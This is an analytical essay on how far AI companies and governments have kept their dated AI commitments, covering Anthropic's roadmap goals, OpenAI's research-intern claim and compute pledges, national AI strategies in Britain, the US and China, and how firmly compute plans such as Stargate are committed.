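Anthropic's data-retention goal shows how a company can meet a goal while telling outsiders little. Anthropic lets many customers use Claude without storing their data, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. In February it said it would study the problem and set new goals based on the study, but the details also allowed it to announce within six weeks that it would set none. Anthropic finished the report three days early and took that option on 5 May. It said a major project on data retention was under way and other internal processes would keep the work moving. That may be true, but outsiders no longer have a date by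 which to expect a result.

The policy proposals for governments were easier to verify. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is dated June, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* covered it three weeks before the deadline. The framework is public, so readers can judge whether it is as "ambitious" as Anthropic promised.

### The goals that slipped or changed

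The study of a secure research environment was meant to establish how Anthropic would work under extreme security, and how much slower that work would be. In the first phase, Anthropic was to list the necessary components and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before this phase was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to put the resources into its wider security upgrades. For part of the summer, the main text of the Roadmap gave the new deadline as 15 September, while the log gave it as 30 September. Anthropic corrected the main text in late July.

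In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, but had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". It is debatable how much that omission counts against the company, because physical controls were part of the overall project but the first phase strictly required only the inventory and the analysis.

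The delayed study still seems to have been useful. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

Both the delay and the omission came from a decision to do other work first. The Roadmap allows for this, since Anthropic says only that it will try not to weaken a goal "because we simply can't execute". Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible change of priorities from a failure to execute, because the company both assigns its staff and explains the result.

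The second April project, provable inference, is a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of model weights. Without such a check, an intruder might alter a model after training without anyone noticing. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems. It now calls the project "inference verification" because, it says, there are several ways to get high assurance and the old name suggested only one. That is a reasonable technical point, but the original goal was to sign outputs "reliably, provably", so a strict assessment would depend on how much the prototype proves.

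The Constitution goal had the most complicated history. Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company planned to keep the document current, check its training data against it, and test whether Claude's behaviour matched it. It also planned to thoroughly test its own methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

In July Anthropic changed the deadline for updating the public text from 90 days after a relevant internal update to 90 days after the company deployed a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic revised the text on 1 January and deployed such a model, even internally, on 1 June, the old wording would require publication by 1 April and the new wording by 30 August. Anthropic described the edit as a clarification.

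Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after it was due. The company said it had kept the public text up to date and assessed its models' behaviour, and that its recent safety reports all included evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It had tested its methods on misbehaving models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also checked a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing this check routinely.

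Stopping a check that finds nothing may be a sensible way to save staff time, but the check might have caught a problem in later training data. A recent repeat again found nothing. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective. For now, it lists no dated goals under alignment, and its only remaining promise there is to keep the public Constitution current.

The two goals that Anthropic set in October are both about policy and are due by mid-January 2027. The first is a proposal on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. The second concerns how governments might control the pace of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines possible legislation on both subjects, so Anthropic has already done some of the thinking in public. The second goal would be hard to fail,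 because the company can also meet it by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

### How the success rate depends on the counting

Seven of the twelve goals are closed. An outsider could honestly report Anthropic's success rate as anything from 14% to 100%.

| Counting rule | Goals met | Goals counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the retired goal; accept new dates and "broadly achieved" | 6 | 6 | 100% |
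| Count the retired goal as missed; otherwise the same | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Require the original date and the whole goal | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Also settle every doubt about date or scope against Anthropic | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Count as met only what outsiders can confirm for themselves | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The 71% figure is the fairest of these because it measures Anthropic against what the company first wrote. The secure-environment study counts as missed because it was late, and the Constitution goal counts as missed because it was incomplete. Giving half credit for the Constitution goal would raise the rate to 79% (5.5 ÷ 7).

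The 29% figure depends on three doubts about whether Anthropic kept its commitments. Anthropic logged the launch of its moonshot projects as complete "by" 2 April, one day after the deadline, without giving the exact day. The red-teaming results leave out chemical weapons, and the inference prototype may prove less than the original wording suggested. Failing Anthropic on all three would be harsh, but it would not misstate any facts.

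Only the policy proposals pass the last test, because the other results are inside the company. A generous reader might add provable inference, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post on its progress, which would make the rate 29%. An outsider who accepts the 71% is therefore relying mostly on the company's own account, though the low rate here doesn't suggest that Anthropic is lying about the rest.

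Counting goals met early also inflates the success rate. The red-teaming goal was not due until January 2027 and is in the table only because Anthropic finished early. If the work had been going badly, the goal would still be open and would not have counted against the company. Leaving it out gives four successes among the six goals whose original dates have passed, or 67%.

The goals also differ in difficulty. Three of the five that Anthropic met on their original terms called for it to choose projects, write an internal report or publish proposals, which a company can do whenever it decides to. Only the red-teaming system and the inference prototype could have failed for technical reasons. This partly supports the critics' complaint about easy goals, although Anthropic met both of the harder ones, which is better than the critics might have expected.

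Anthropic's stated confidence in its goals could help settle that argument, but its archive gives a confidence level for only four of the seven closed goals, which is too few so far. The company was "highly confident" that it would start the moonshot projects and finish the data-retention report, and it did both. It was moderately confident about the red-teaming goal, which it also met.

For the Constitution goal, Anthropic had moderate confidence in the interpretability work, which it says it delivered, and high confidence in the rest of its alignment assessments. On a plain reading, that high confidence covered the thorough testing of its methods, which fell short.

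Two successes are only weak evidence that Anthropic's confidence is well judged. Suppose "highly confident" means a 90% chance of success. Two such goals would both succeed 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If Anthropic were badly overconfident and the true chance were 60%, both would still succeed 36% of the time. Two successes therefore favour 90% over 60% by only about two to one. Judging Anthropic's confidence would take perhaps a few dozen goals with stated probabilities.

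### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's best-known dated goal is about capability rather than safety. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. This was literally a cautious forecast, but listeners had good reason to treat it as a target because Altman was talking about his own company's work and called these objectives the "core thrust" of its research programme.

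On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached "the goal" of building a research intern, which it defined as a system that a person can direct to complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By then, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) reported Altman as having said that OpenAI "would" have one. In less than a year, people had come to treat a plausible outcome as a promise that the company had kept.

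Gear Live also points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That is fair, though OpenAI did not invent the whole definition after seeing the results. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the planned intern as able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days. It also called the intern "autonomous", whereas the September definition specifies human direction. This may be a difference of emphasis, since interns normally have supervisors, but human direction makes the goal easier to meet.

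Most of OpenAI's evidence shows that its researchers use AI agents heavily:

- By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000.
- Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation.
- Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began tracking in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power.
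- One team that used to hold office hours for colleagues with technical problems had stopped, after attendance fell.

These figures suggest that the agents are at least somewhat useful, since busy researchers would not keep using them otherwise. But the figures don't measure whether an agent can finish a research task. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of an agent's work adds the same amount to that figure whether or not the agent succeeds.

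OpenAI measured success more directly, using an AI classifier to judge the outcome of tasks that researchers had given to agents. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once.

Such help doesn't contradict OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction. The larger difficulty is that OpenAI's written account gives no figure for tasks that take a few days, which is much longer than four to eight hours. The definition requires only that the system can do some multi-day tasks and sets no minimum success rate, so one completed task would arguably be enough. OpenAI's claim is probably true under its own definition, but the definition was too loose for outsiders to learn much from the claim.

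OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The goal has an actor, an outcome and a date, but no measure of success. OpenAI still has more than a year to say which tasks the system would have to complete, how often, and with how much help. If it waits until March 2028, it will again be able to fit the definition to the system it has built.

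### Older promises to governments and the public

In July 2023, seven AI companies made their first major promises to a government when they agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Nine more companies signed later. The commitments took effect immediately and included testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limits.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30), and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

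Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. They also did poorly on encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for helping people identify AI-made images and audio, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no systems that generate either. The other half averaged 84%.

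A company could score zero in this study without breaking a promise, because a zero means only that it had not published sufficient evidence. Most commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this point, but note that at least one company had publicly met each question on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more.

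In other respects the scoring was lenient. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two people scored each question independently, and at first they agreed on only 76% of the answers, largely because the wording of the commitments left it unclear what a company had promised. If trained readers disagreed that often, the companies could hardly have known exactly what they had to do.

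OpenAI made a more specific promise in the same month. It announced a team to work out how to control AI much more capable than humans, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over four years. In May 2024, less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, wrote as he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never allocated it close to 20%.

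This promise was hard to grade, despite its precise number, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team received. The promise also covered only computing power "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, for example, a fifth of the original amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still supply the rest. But it has disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power, and most people would call that a broken promise.

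The promise sixteen companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks was much easier to check. It was due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Ten months later, METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks. Even if all twelve had made the Seoul promise, at least four of the sixteen had still not kept it. xAI is a borderline case because it had published only a draft by the end of February 2025.

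No government or summit penalised the companies that missed the date. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments that more than sixteen companies had made by then, and urged governments to enforce the transparency of the companies' plans. The number of signatories was growing faster than the number of companies that had demonstrably kept their commitments.

Anthropic is unusual in having published a list of its own failures. In October 2024, after a year under its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic reported four ways in which it had not met the full letter of the policy:

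- It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks it had specified for testing whether a model could act on its own, without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

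The late tests are the least serious of the four lapses Anthropic published. Weak testing methods matter more, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, but nobody outside the company could confirm that. Still, outsiders would probably not have learned of some of them if Anthropic had kept quiet, and a company that publishes its lapses deserves more trust than one that claims a perfect record.

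Anthropic responded to the weak testing methods by tracking the gaps so that it could avoid them. In the other three cases, it changed the policy by moving to the six-month testing interval, clarifying the wording about replacement tasks, and noting that its methods could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. The longer interval may well have led to better tests, as Anthropic intended. It also made another missed deadline less likely, whether or not the tests improved.

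## How national AI strategies and official outlooks treat the near and the far, and with what results

Anthropic could lengthen its testing interval because it wrote the policy. A government can change a national AI strategy about as freely, because the strategy is a plan and not a law. But governments also issue binding orders with deadlines, and auditors and academics have checked some of these line by line.

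Britain, the United States and China separate the near term from the long term differently. Britain sets dates for most of its actions and publishes its scenarios separately. American presidents set deadlines in executive orders, while the country's main AI plan has few. China sets targets for particular years, some a decade or more away.

### Britain's ten-year strategy

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) lists 39 key actions. Ten are short-term (the next three months), 15 are medium-term (the next six) and 14 are long-term ("next 12 months and beyond"), so the list has no dates more than a year away. For the rest of the decade, the strategy sets only goals, such as having "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world".

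The later actions are also vaguer. Six of the ten short-term actions are to publish a document or hold a consultation, and anyone can check whether the government has done so. Only three of the 14 long-term actions are as definite: a review of semiconductor supply chains and two new programmes. In most of the others, the government promises to "consider", "explore" or "continue" something, or to "work with" someone.

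Some near-term deadlines still slipped. The government opened its consultation on AI and copyright on time, but its defence AI strategy, due in December 2021, came out in June 2022. A white paper on regulating AI and a review of the country's computing needs were both due by March 2022 and appeared a year late.

The UK government had also promised "detailed and measurable plans" before the end of 2021. It published an update, *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan* (2022), the following July, but was still "committed to developing appropriate metrics". The update mixes the 39 actions with work that was never on the list, such as a crop map of England made with AI, rather than going through the actions one by one. It describes much of what departments were doing, but readers can't tell from it how much of the strategy they had carried out.

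### A date for every recommendation

The next British plan was much easier to check. In January 2025 the technology investor Matt Clifford gave the government 50 recommendations. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) answers each one and gives it a delivery date. The government agreed with 47 and partly agreed with two. It said only that it had launched a consultation on the remaining one, which concerned copyright.

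For 20 of the 50, however, the date is only for an update or further details. For example, the government agreed to "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem" and promised an update in autumn 2025, which it could deliver on time without changing how it buys anything.

A year later, the UK government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that it had met its "commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". In her foreword, the technology secretary shortened this to "met 38 of the 50 actions". The two claims differ because the government had often committed to less than Clifford recommended, and occasionally to more.

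One smaller commitment concerned sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Clifford wanted the government to work with regulators to introduce them, and the government promised to identify priority sectors and report on progress. By January 2026 some regulators had their own sandboxes, but the government had only called for evidence on one covering the whole economy. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

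In another case the government promised more than Clifford had asked for. He recommended expanding the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The government agreed, promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models, and said it intended to give the institute a legal basis. Its 2026 report described £240 million of funding and tests of 30 models, but the report's account of AI safety work didn't mention the consultation or the institute's legal status. The government could fairly mark Clifford's recommendation as met, but not everything it had promised in response.

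The figure of 38 out of 50 is harsh in one respect, since eight of the actions weren't due until after January 2026. Depending on how many of those eight the government finished early, it had met between 30 and 38 of the other 42, or 71% to 90%. Readers can work out the exact figure from the UK government's public dashboard, which shows the status of every action, but they couldn't have done so for the 2021 strategy.

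Britain considers the more distant future in a separate document, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Its disclaimers make it hard to mistake a scenario for a promise. But it leaves out government action, so it doesn't connect to the plan. The government could connect the two by showing which of the plan's 50 actions would still make sense in each of the five scenarios.

### American orders with deadlines

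An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, often with a fixed number of days to act. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined two orders that President Trump signed in 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They divided the three texts into 45 requirements of three kinds: those with a deadline, those that called for a definite action but set no deadline, and continuing duties with no particular end product. In late 2022 they searched for public evidence that agencies had complied, giving them the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases.

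They could verify that agencies had carried out about 27% of the requirements. Agencies had missed 16%, and for the other 58% the researchers couldn't tell. (The paper gives the first group as 11 requirements, but 12 fits both the percentage and the total of 45.)

Among the requirements in the two orders, agencies did better on those with a deadline and a specific product. But they carried out none of the four dated requirements in the act. The act required the White House budget office to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021, and agencies to publish plans for following it by April 2022. The guidance had still not appeared by late 2022, so agencies had nothing on which to base their plans.

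Many of the completed tasks were late. A report on cloud computing for AI research missed its deadline by about 16 months, as did guidance on how agencies should regulate AI.

That second delay left agencies about six months to publish their own plans for regulating AI, which were due in May 2021. By November 2022, only five of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues thought were covered had published them, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section. The actual compliance rate may be higher, because the government never made clear which agencies had to comply. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee but got no answer.

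President Biden's order of October 2023 went better, at least at first. *By the Numbers*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counted 150 requirements in it. After 90 days the White House reported that agencies had completed 21, and Stanford HAI could confirm completion or substantial progress on 19. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, checked 13 management and hiring requirements due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

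GAO chose those 13 requirements because it was clear what agencies had to do, so meeting all of them doesn't show how agencies did on the rest. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody can know how agencies would have done on the later deadlines.

Agencies did worse on older requirements, even after auditors drew attention to them. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations for fully meeting federal AI requirements. By July 2025 agencies had acted on four, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The budget office issued its guidance on using and buying AI more than two years late, in two memoranda of March and September 2024.

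### An American plan mostly without deadlines

Trump's AI order of January 2025 gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* almost exactly on time, on 23 July. The plan describes its actions as recommendations to federal agencies, and most have no deadline of their own. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said he expected agencies to carry out the policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Readers could easily have taken this forecast for a promise because it concerned the administration's own work.

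Outsiders had to make America's AI Action Plan checkable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a tracker of which body was responsible for each action. Sources also differ on the number of actions, which GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* gives as more than 90 and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) gives as 103.

By 27 August 2026, about 13 months after publication, the administration had completed seven of those 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Another nine were in progress, and the Wilson Center could not verify the remaining 33 from public information. The administration had therefore completed 7% of its plan, or 59% if partly completed recommendations are included. "Completed" means only that an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as a document or a programme.

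Agencies did best where they only had to issue a document, and worse where they needed construction, money from Congress, or agreement from companies and foreign governments. For example, the plan called for exporting complete packages of American AI technology, and an executive order issued the same day gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme to do this. By August 2026 the programme existed and had received 78 applications, but the department had not publicly named any packages. The Department of Energy had chosen four federal sites for data centres, but the audit found no finished data centre or new power supply that resulted from the plan.

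The Wilson Center blames the lack of finished infrastructure more on how hard it has become to build in America than on the administration. That is plausible after only 13 months. But nobody said when the projects should be finished, so it is difficult to judge whether they are late.

### China's target years

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a three-stage AI plan in 2017. China was to keep pace with the world's most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set targets for the size of the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and one trillion by 2030.

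The plan is harder to assess than its numerical targets suggest. By 2022 China's industry ministry already put the core industry above 400 billion yuan, three years ahead of schedule. But the total depends heavily on which companies count as "core", and the government that set the target also calculates the total. A larger industry also doesn't show that China leads the world in any area of research.

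In August 2025 China's State Council issued a further plan, AI Plus, to spread AI through the economy. It set targets for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The plan gives no measure for the 2035 target. The earlier two have numbers, but the plan doesn't define the penetration rate, which could mean the share of people, firms or devices. It is also unclear how often someone must use an agent to count.

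### Which countries measure results

To tell whether its policy is working, a government needs indicators, such as the number of AI researchers or the share of companies that use AI, and not just a list of completed actions. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) started with 56 possible indicators and searched the main AI documents of 13 countries for matches. The search was part of work on revising Brazil's strategy.

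Twelve of the 13 countries had a strategy, and five used indicators systematically: Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea. Britain, France and India planned to add some. Australia, Chile, China and the United States neither relied on indicators nor planned to. The classification is somewhat rough. For example, the paper reports no quantitative metrics in the Chinese plan, although the plan sets targets for the size of the industry.

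Evaluating a national AI strategy takes more than indicators. Argentina's strategy had more than 70 indicators but didn't identify their data sources. Australia's plan had budgets and schedules but no clear indicators. Canada published its strategy in 2017 and its first progress report in 2023.

Indicators also can't show what caused a change. The number of AI companies in a country might double because of government grants, or because ChatGPT made investors everywhere enthusiastic about AI. A government that wants credit for the increase should at least compare it with changes in similar countries.

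### How official outlooks describe 2030

Official outlooks commit governments to even less. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, but the report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't necessarily represent any government's views.

The report's chapter on 2030 combines forecasts with scenarios. One easily checked forecast comes from a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Another forecast is confusing because its starting point is unclear. The chapter's summary projects that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text gives about 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Both figures fit fivefold annual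 growth, the first over three years (5³ = 125) and the second over five (5⁵ = 3,125).

The four OECD scenarios have no probabilities. Each describes what AI can do in 2030, how it got there, and a historical parallel.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
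| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can handle longer tasks | Discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Later evidence can count for or against an individual scenario, although nobody can score all four as a set. In "progress stalls", AI reaches fundamental limits after 2025. This might happen because larger models bring smaller gains, investment falls, or researchers find no major new methods.

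The length of the software tasks that AI can complete is a good test, because Bengio and colleagues use it themselves. They reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months. In March 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. At that rate, the figure would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, 20 months later (2^(20/7) ≈ 7). That November, METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had switched to new, harder tasks, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the gap between one hour and 27 is too large for the change of tasks alone to explain.

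This is strong evidence that AI progress did not stall soon after 2025. It could still stall later, as progress in aircraft did after three decades of rapid gains, but AI would then level off well above the abilities in the scenario, at least in software.

The scenario's description of unreliable AI has held up better. A model that fails half of its day-long tasks still needs a person to check its work. An outsider judging this part of the scenario would want to know the length of the longest tasks that models complete 95% or 99% of the time.

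The same figures suggest that the "progress continues" scenario may underestimate the pace of progress in software. A working month is about 160 hours, roughly six times the 27-hour figure. AI would reach month-long tasks in about nine months at METR's latest rate, and in about a year and a half even at the old rate. But the scenario covers much more than software, including dealing with a range of people and some physical work, and METR's measure provides little evidence about either.

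Bengio and colleagues write that monitoring indicators such as AI's performance on real-world tasks will be important, but they don't specify a result that would rule out a scenario. For example, they could have written in February 2026 that a tenfold increase within two years in the length of tasks AI can complete would rule out a stall, which would have avoided later argument about whether it did.

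### Whether deadlines help

The audits seem to show that governments do more of what they put a date on.

| Document | Deadlines | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US orders and an act, 2019–2020 | Some | Lawrence and colleagues | About 27% verified; dated items did better in the orders, but agencies met none of the four in the act |
| US order, October 2023 | Many, counted in days | Stanford HAI | 19 of 21 early requirements verified |
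| Same order | Due by March 2024 | GAO | 13 of 13 selected requirements met |
| US Action Plan, July 2025 | Few | Wilson Center | 7 of 103 completed, 54 partly |
| UK plan, January 2025 | All, but 20 only for news | UK government | 38 of 50 met |

But the comparison can't show that the dates made the difference, because officials tend to put dates on things they can finish easily, such as reports. Suppose a government completes 80% of its planned documents and 20% of its planned building projects, whether or not they have dates. It sets dates for 40 documents and 10 building projects, and leaves 10 documents and 40 building projects undated. It will complete 34 of the 50 dated actions (32 + 2) and 16 of the 50 undated ones (8 + 8). Deadlines would appear to more than double the completion rate, from 32% to 68%, even though they had no effect.

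Dated actions are also easier to verify. Lawrence and colleagues could usually tell whether an agency had met a deadline, while many other requirements had no public product to look for. Some of the 58% they couldn't classify may have been complete.

A deadline isn't enough without the staff to meet it. A later Stanford review, reported by FedScoop, found that only 30% of 266 federal agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, compared with 94% of the large ones. Small agencies may lack the staff to fill the job or to update their websites.

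A fairer test would compare similar actions in the same plan. Britain's dashboard allows a rough version, comparing the 20 recommendations that had dates only for updates with the 30 that had dates for results, after separating reports from harder work. If the recommendations with dates for results did better among actions of similar difficulty, that would be decent evidence that deadlines help.

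Deadlines at least make delays visible. The American report on cloud computing was 16 months late, but no one can tell how late the export packages are because they have no deadline.

### Strategies as steering

Officials can object that grading strategies this way ignores their purpose, which is to show departments, investors and universities the direction a government wants to take. They can add that the government should change course when the facts change. The British government described its 2021 document as "strategic intent at a level intended to guide action over the next ten years".

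Britain's experience supports this defence. In November 2023 the government founded the AI Safety Institute, probably its most important step on AI safety. The 39 actions it listed in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, did not include such an institute. The closest were to set up "horizon scanning" on AI safety and to work out how the public sector could reduce catastrophic risks. An auditor who checked only the list would have given the government little or no credit for the institute, and might have encouraged it to finish a less useful action instead.

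Elections are another reason not to treat a strategy as a contract, since voters who choose a new government may want it to drop the old plan. Trump revoked Biden's order openly, so an auditor should mark its unfinished requirements as withdrawn rather than missed, whether or not revoking it was wise.

The defence works well for ten-year goals, but less well for actions due in three months, when the facts have had little time to change. Britain's regulation white paper was a year late, though the government had wanted to publish it throughout. The missing metrics were a more serious failure than the late documents, because without them the government couldn't tell how well its strategy was working or whether it needed to change.

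## How much of a compute plan is committed

Compute plans almost always state their size, usually in dollars or gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The headline figure often combines data centres that are already running with others that nobody has agreed to pay for, so readers have to break down the total to see how much of the plan is committed.

### Five layers and their paperwork

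| Layer | State of the project | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Chips have power and are doing work | Electricity records, or an inspection of the site |
| Under construction | Builders are at work on a named site | Building and power permits, dated aerial photographs |
| Contracted | Somebody owes money or equipment | The contract, or a securities filing that gives its value, length and cancellation terms |
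| Letter of intent | Two parties expect to sign a contract | The letter, which usually doesn't bind either of them to the deal |
| Hoped for | A company has named a figure | Only the announcement |

Construction can start before a project has permits for all the power it needs. At Stargate Frontier, a Texas campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI, construction was well under way by October 2026, but the company supplying its gas engines had a permit for only 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas approved 2,582 megawatts in November, according to Thomas (2026) in the *Cleanview Newsletter*. A permit doesn't guarantee that the capacity will be built, however, and the state's governor-elect said during her campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits.

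Contracts also vary in how firmly they bind. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites an agreement, disclosed in SpaceX's prospectus, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Counting from October 2026, Anthropic would pay $40 billion over the full term (32 months × $1.25 billion), but only about $3.75 billion if it gave notice at the start.

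Running capacity is often the hardest part of a compute plan to check because companies seldom publish it, which is also why outsiders couldn't verify OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to alignment. Independent trackers such as the research group Epoch AI, which follows 96 of the largest AI sites, help. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* showed 76 of those sites operating and 20 under construction. But an operating site may be only partly built, so the number of sites doesn't measure how many gigawatts are running.

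### Stargate and OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says the new company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and "will begin deploying $100 billion immediately". Judging by the verbs, the $500 billion is a goal and the $100 billion is a commitment. But OpenAI didn't define "deploying" or set an end date, so the company could arguably have met this commitment by signing a single lease.

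In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts. Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape* reported that this brought Stargate to more than 5 of its promised 10 gigawatts, but nearly all of that capacity had yet to be built. The first buildings at the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, began running that September. A year later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed another site as under construction and projected its capacity for the end of 2028. The four years are almost half over, but these figures don't show how much money has been spent, so an outsider can't tell whether the $500 billion is on schedule.

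Some of the financing shrank. A letter of intent for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026) reported that in August Nvidia also reduced a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion.

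The smaller guarantee backs a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives the whole campus as 8 gigawatts, while *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives it as 10. The guarantee therefore backs 53% of the campus by the first figure, or 43% by the second.

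OpenAI's overall total has fallen and then risen. In November 2025 Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later OpenAI told investors it was aiming for around $600 billion by 2030. In July 2026 that figure was reportedly set to rise to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and a private presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

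| Date | Total | Period | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion (Stargate only) | Four years | Public |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Public |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Investors and public |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | To 2030 | Press reports |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Private presentation |

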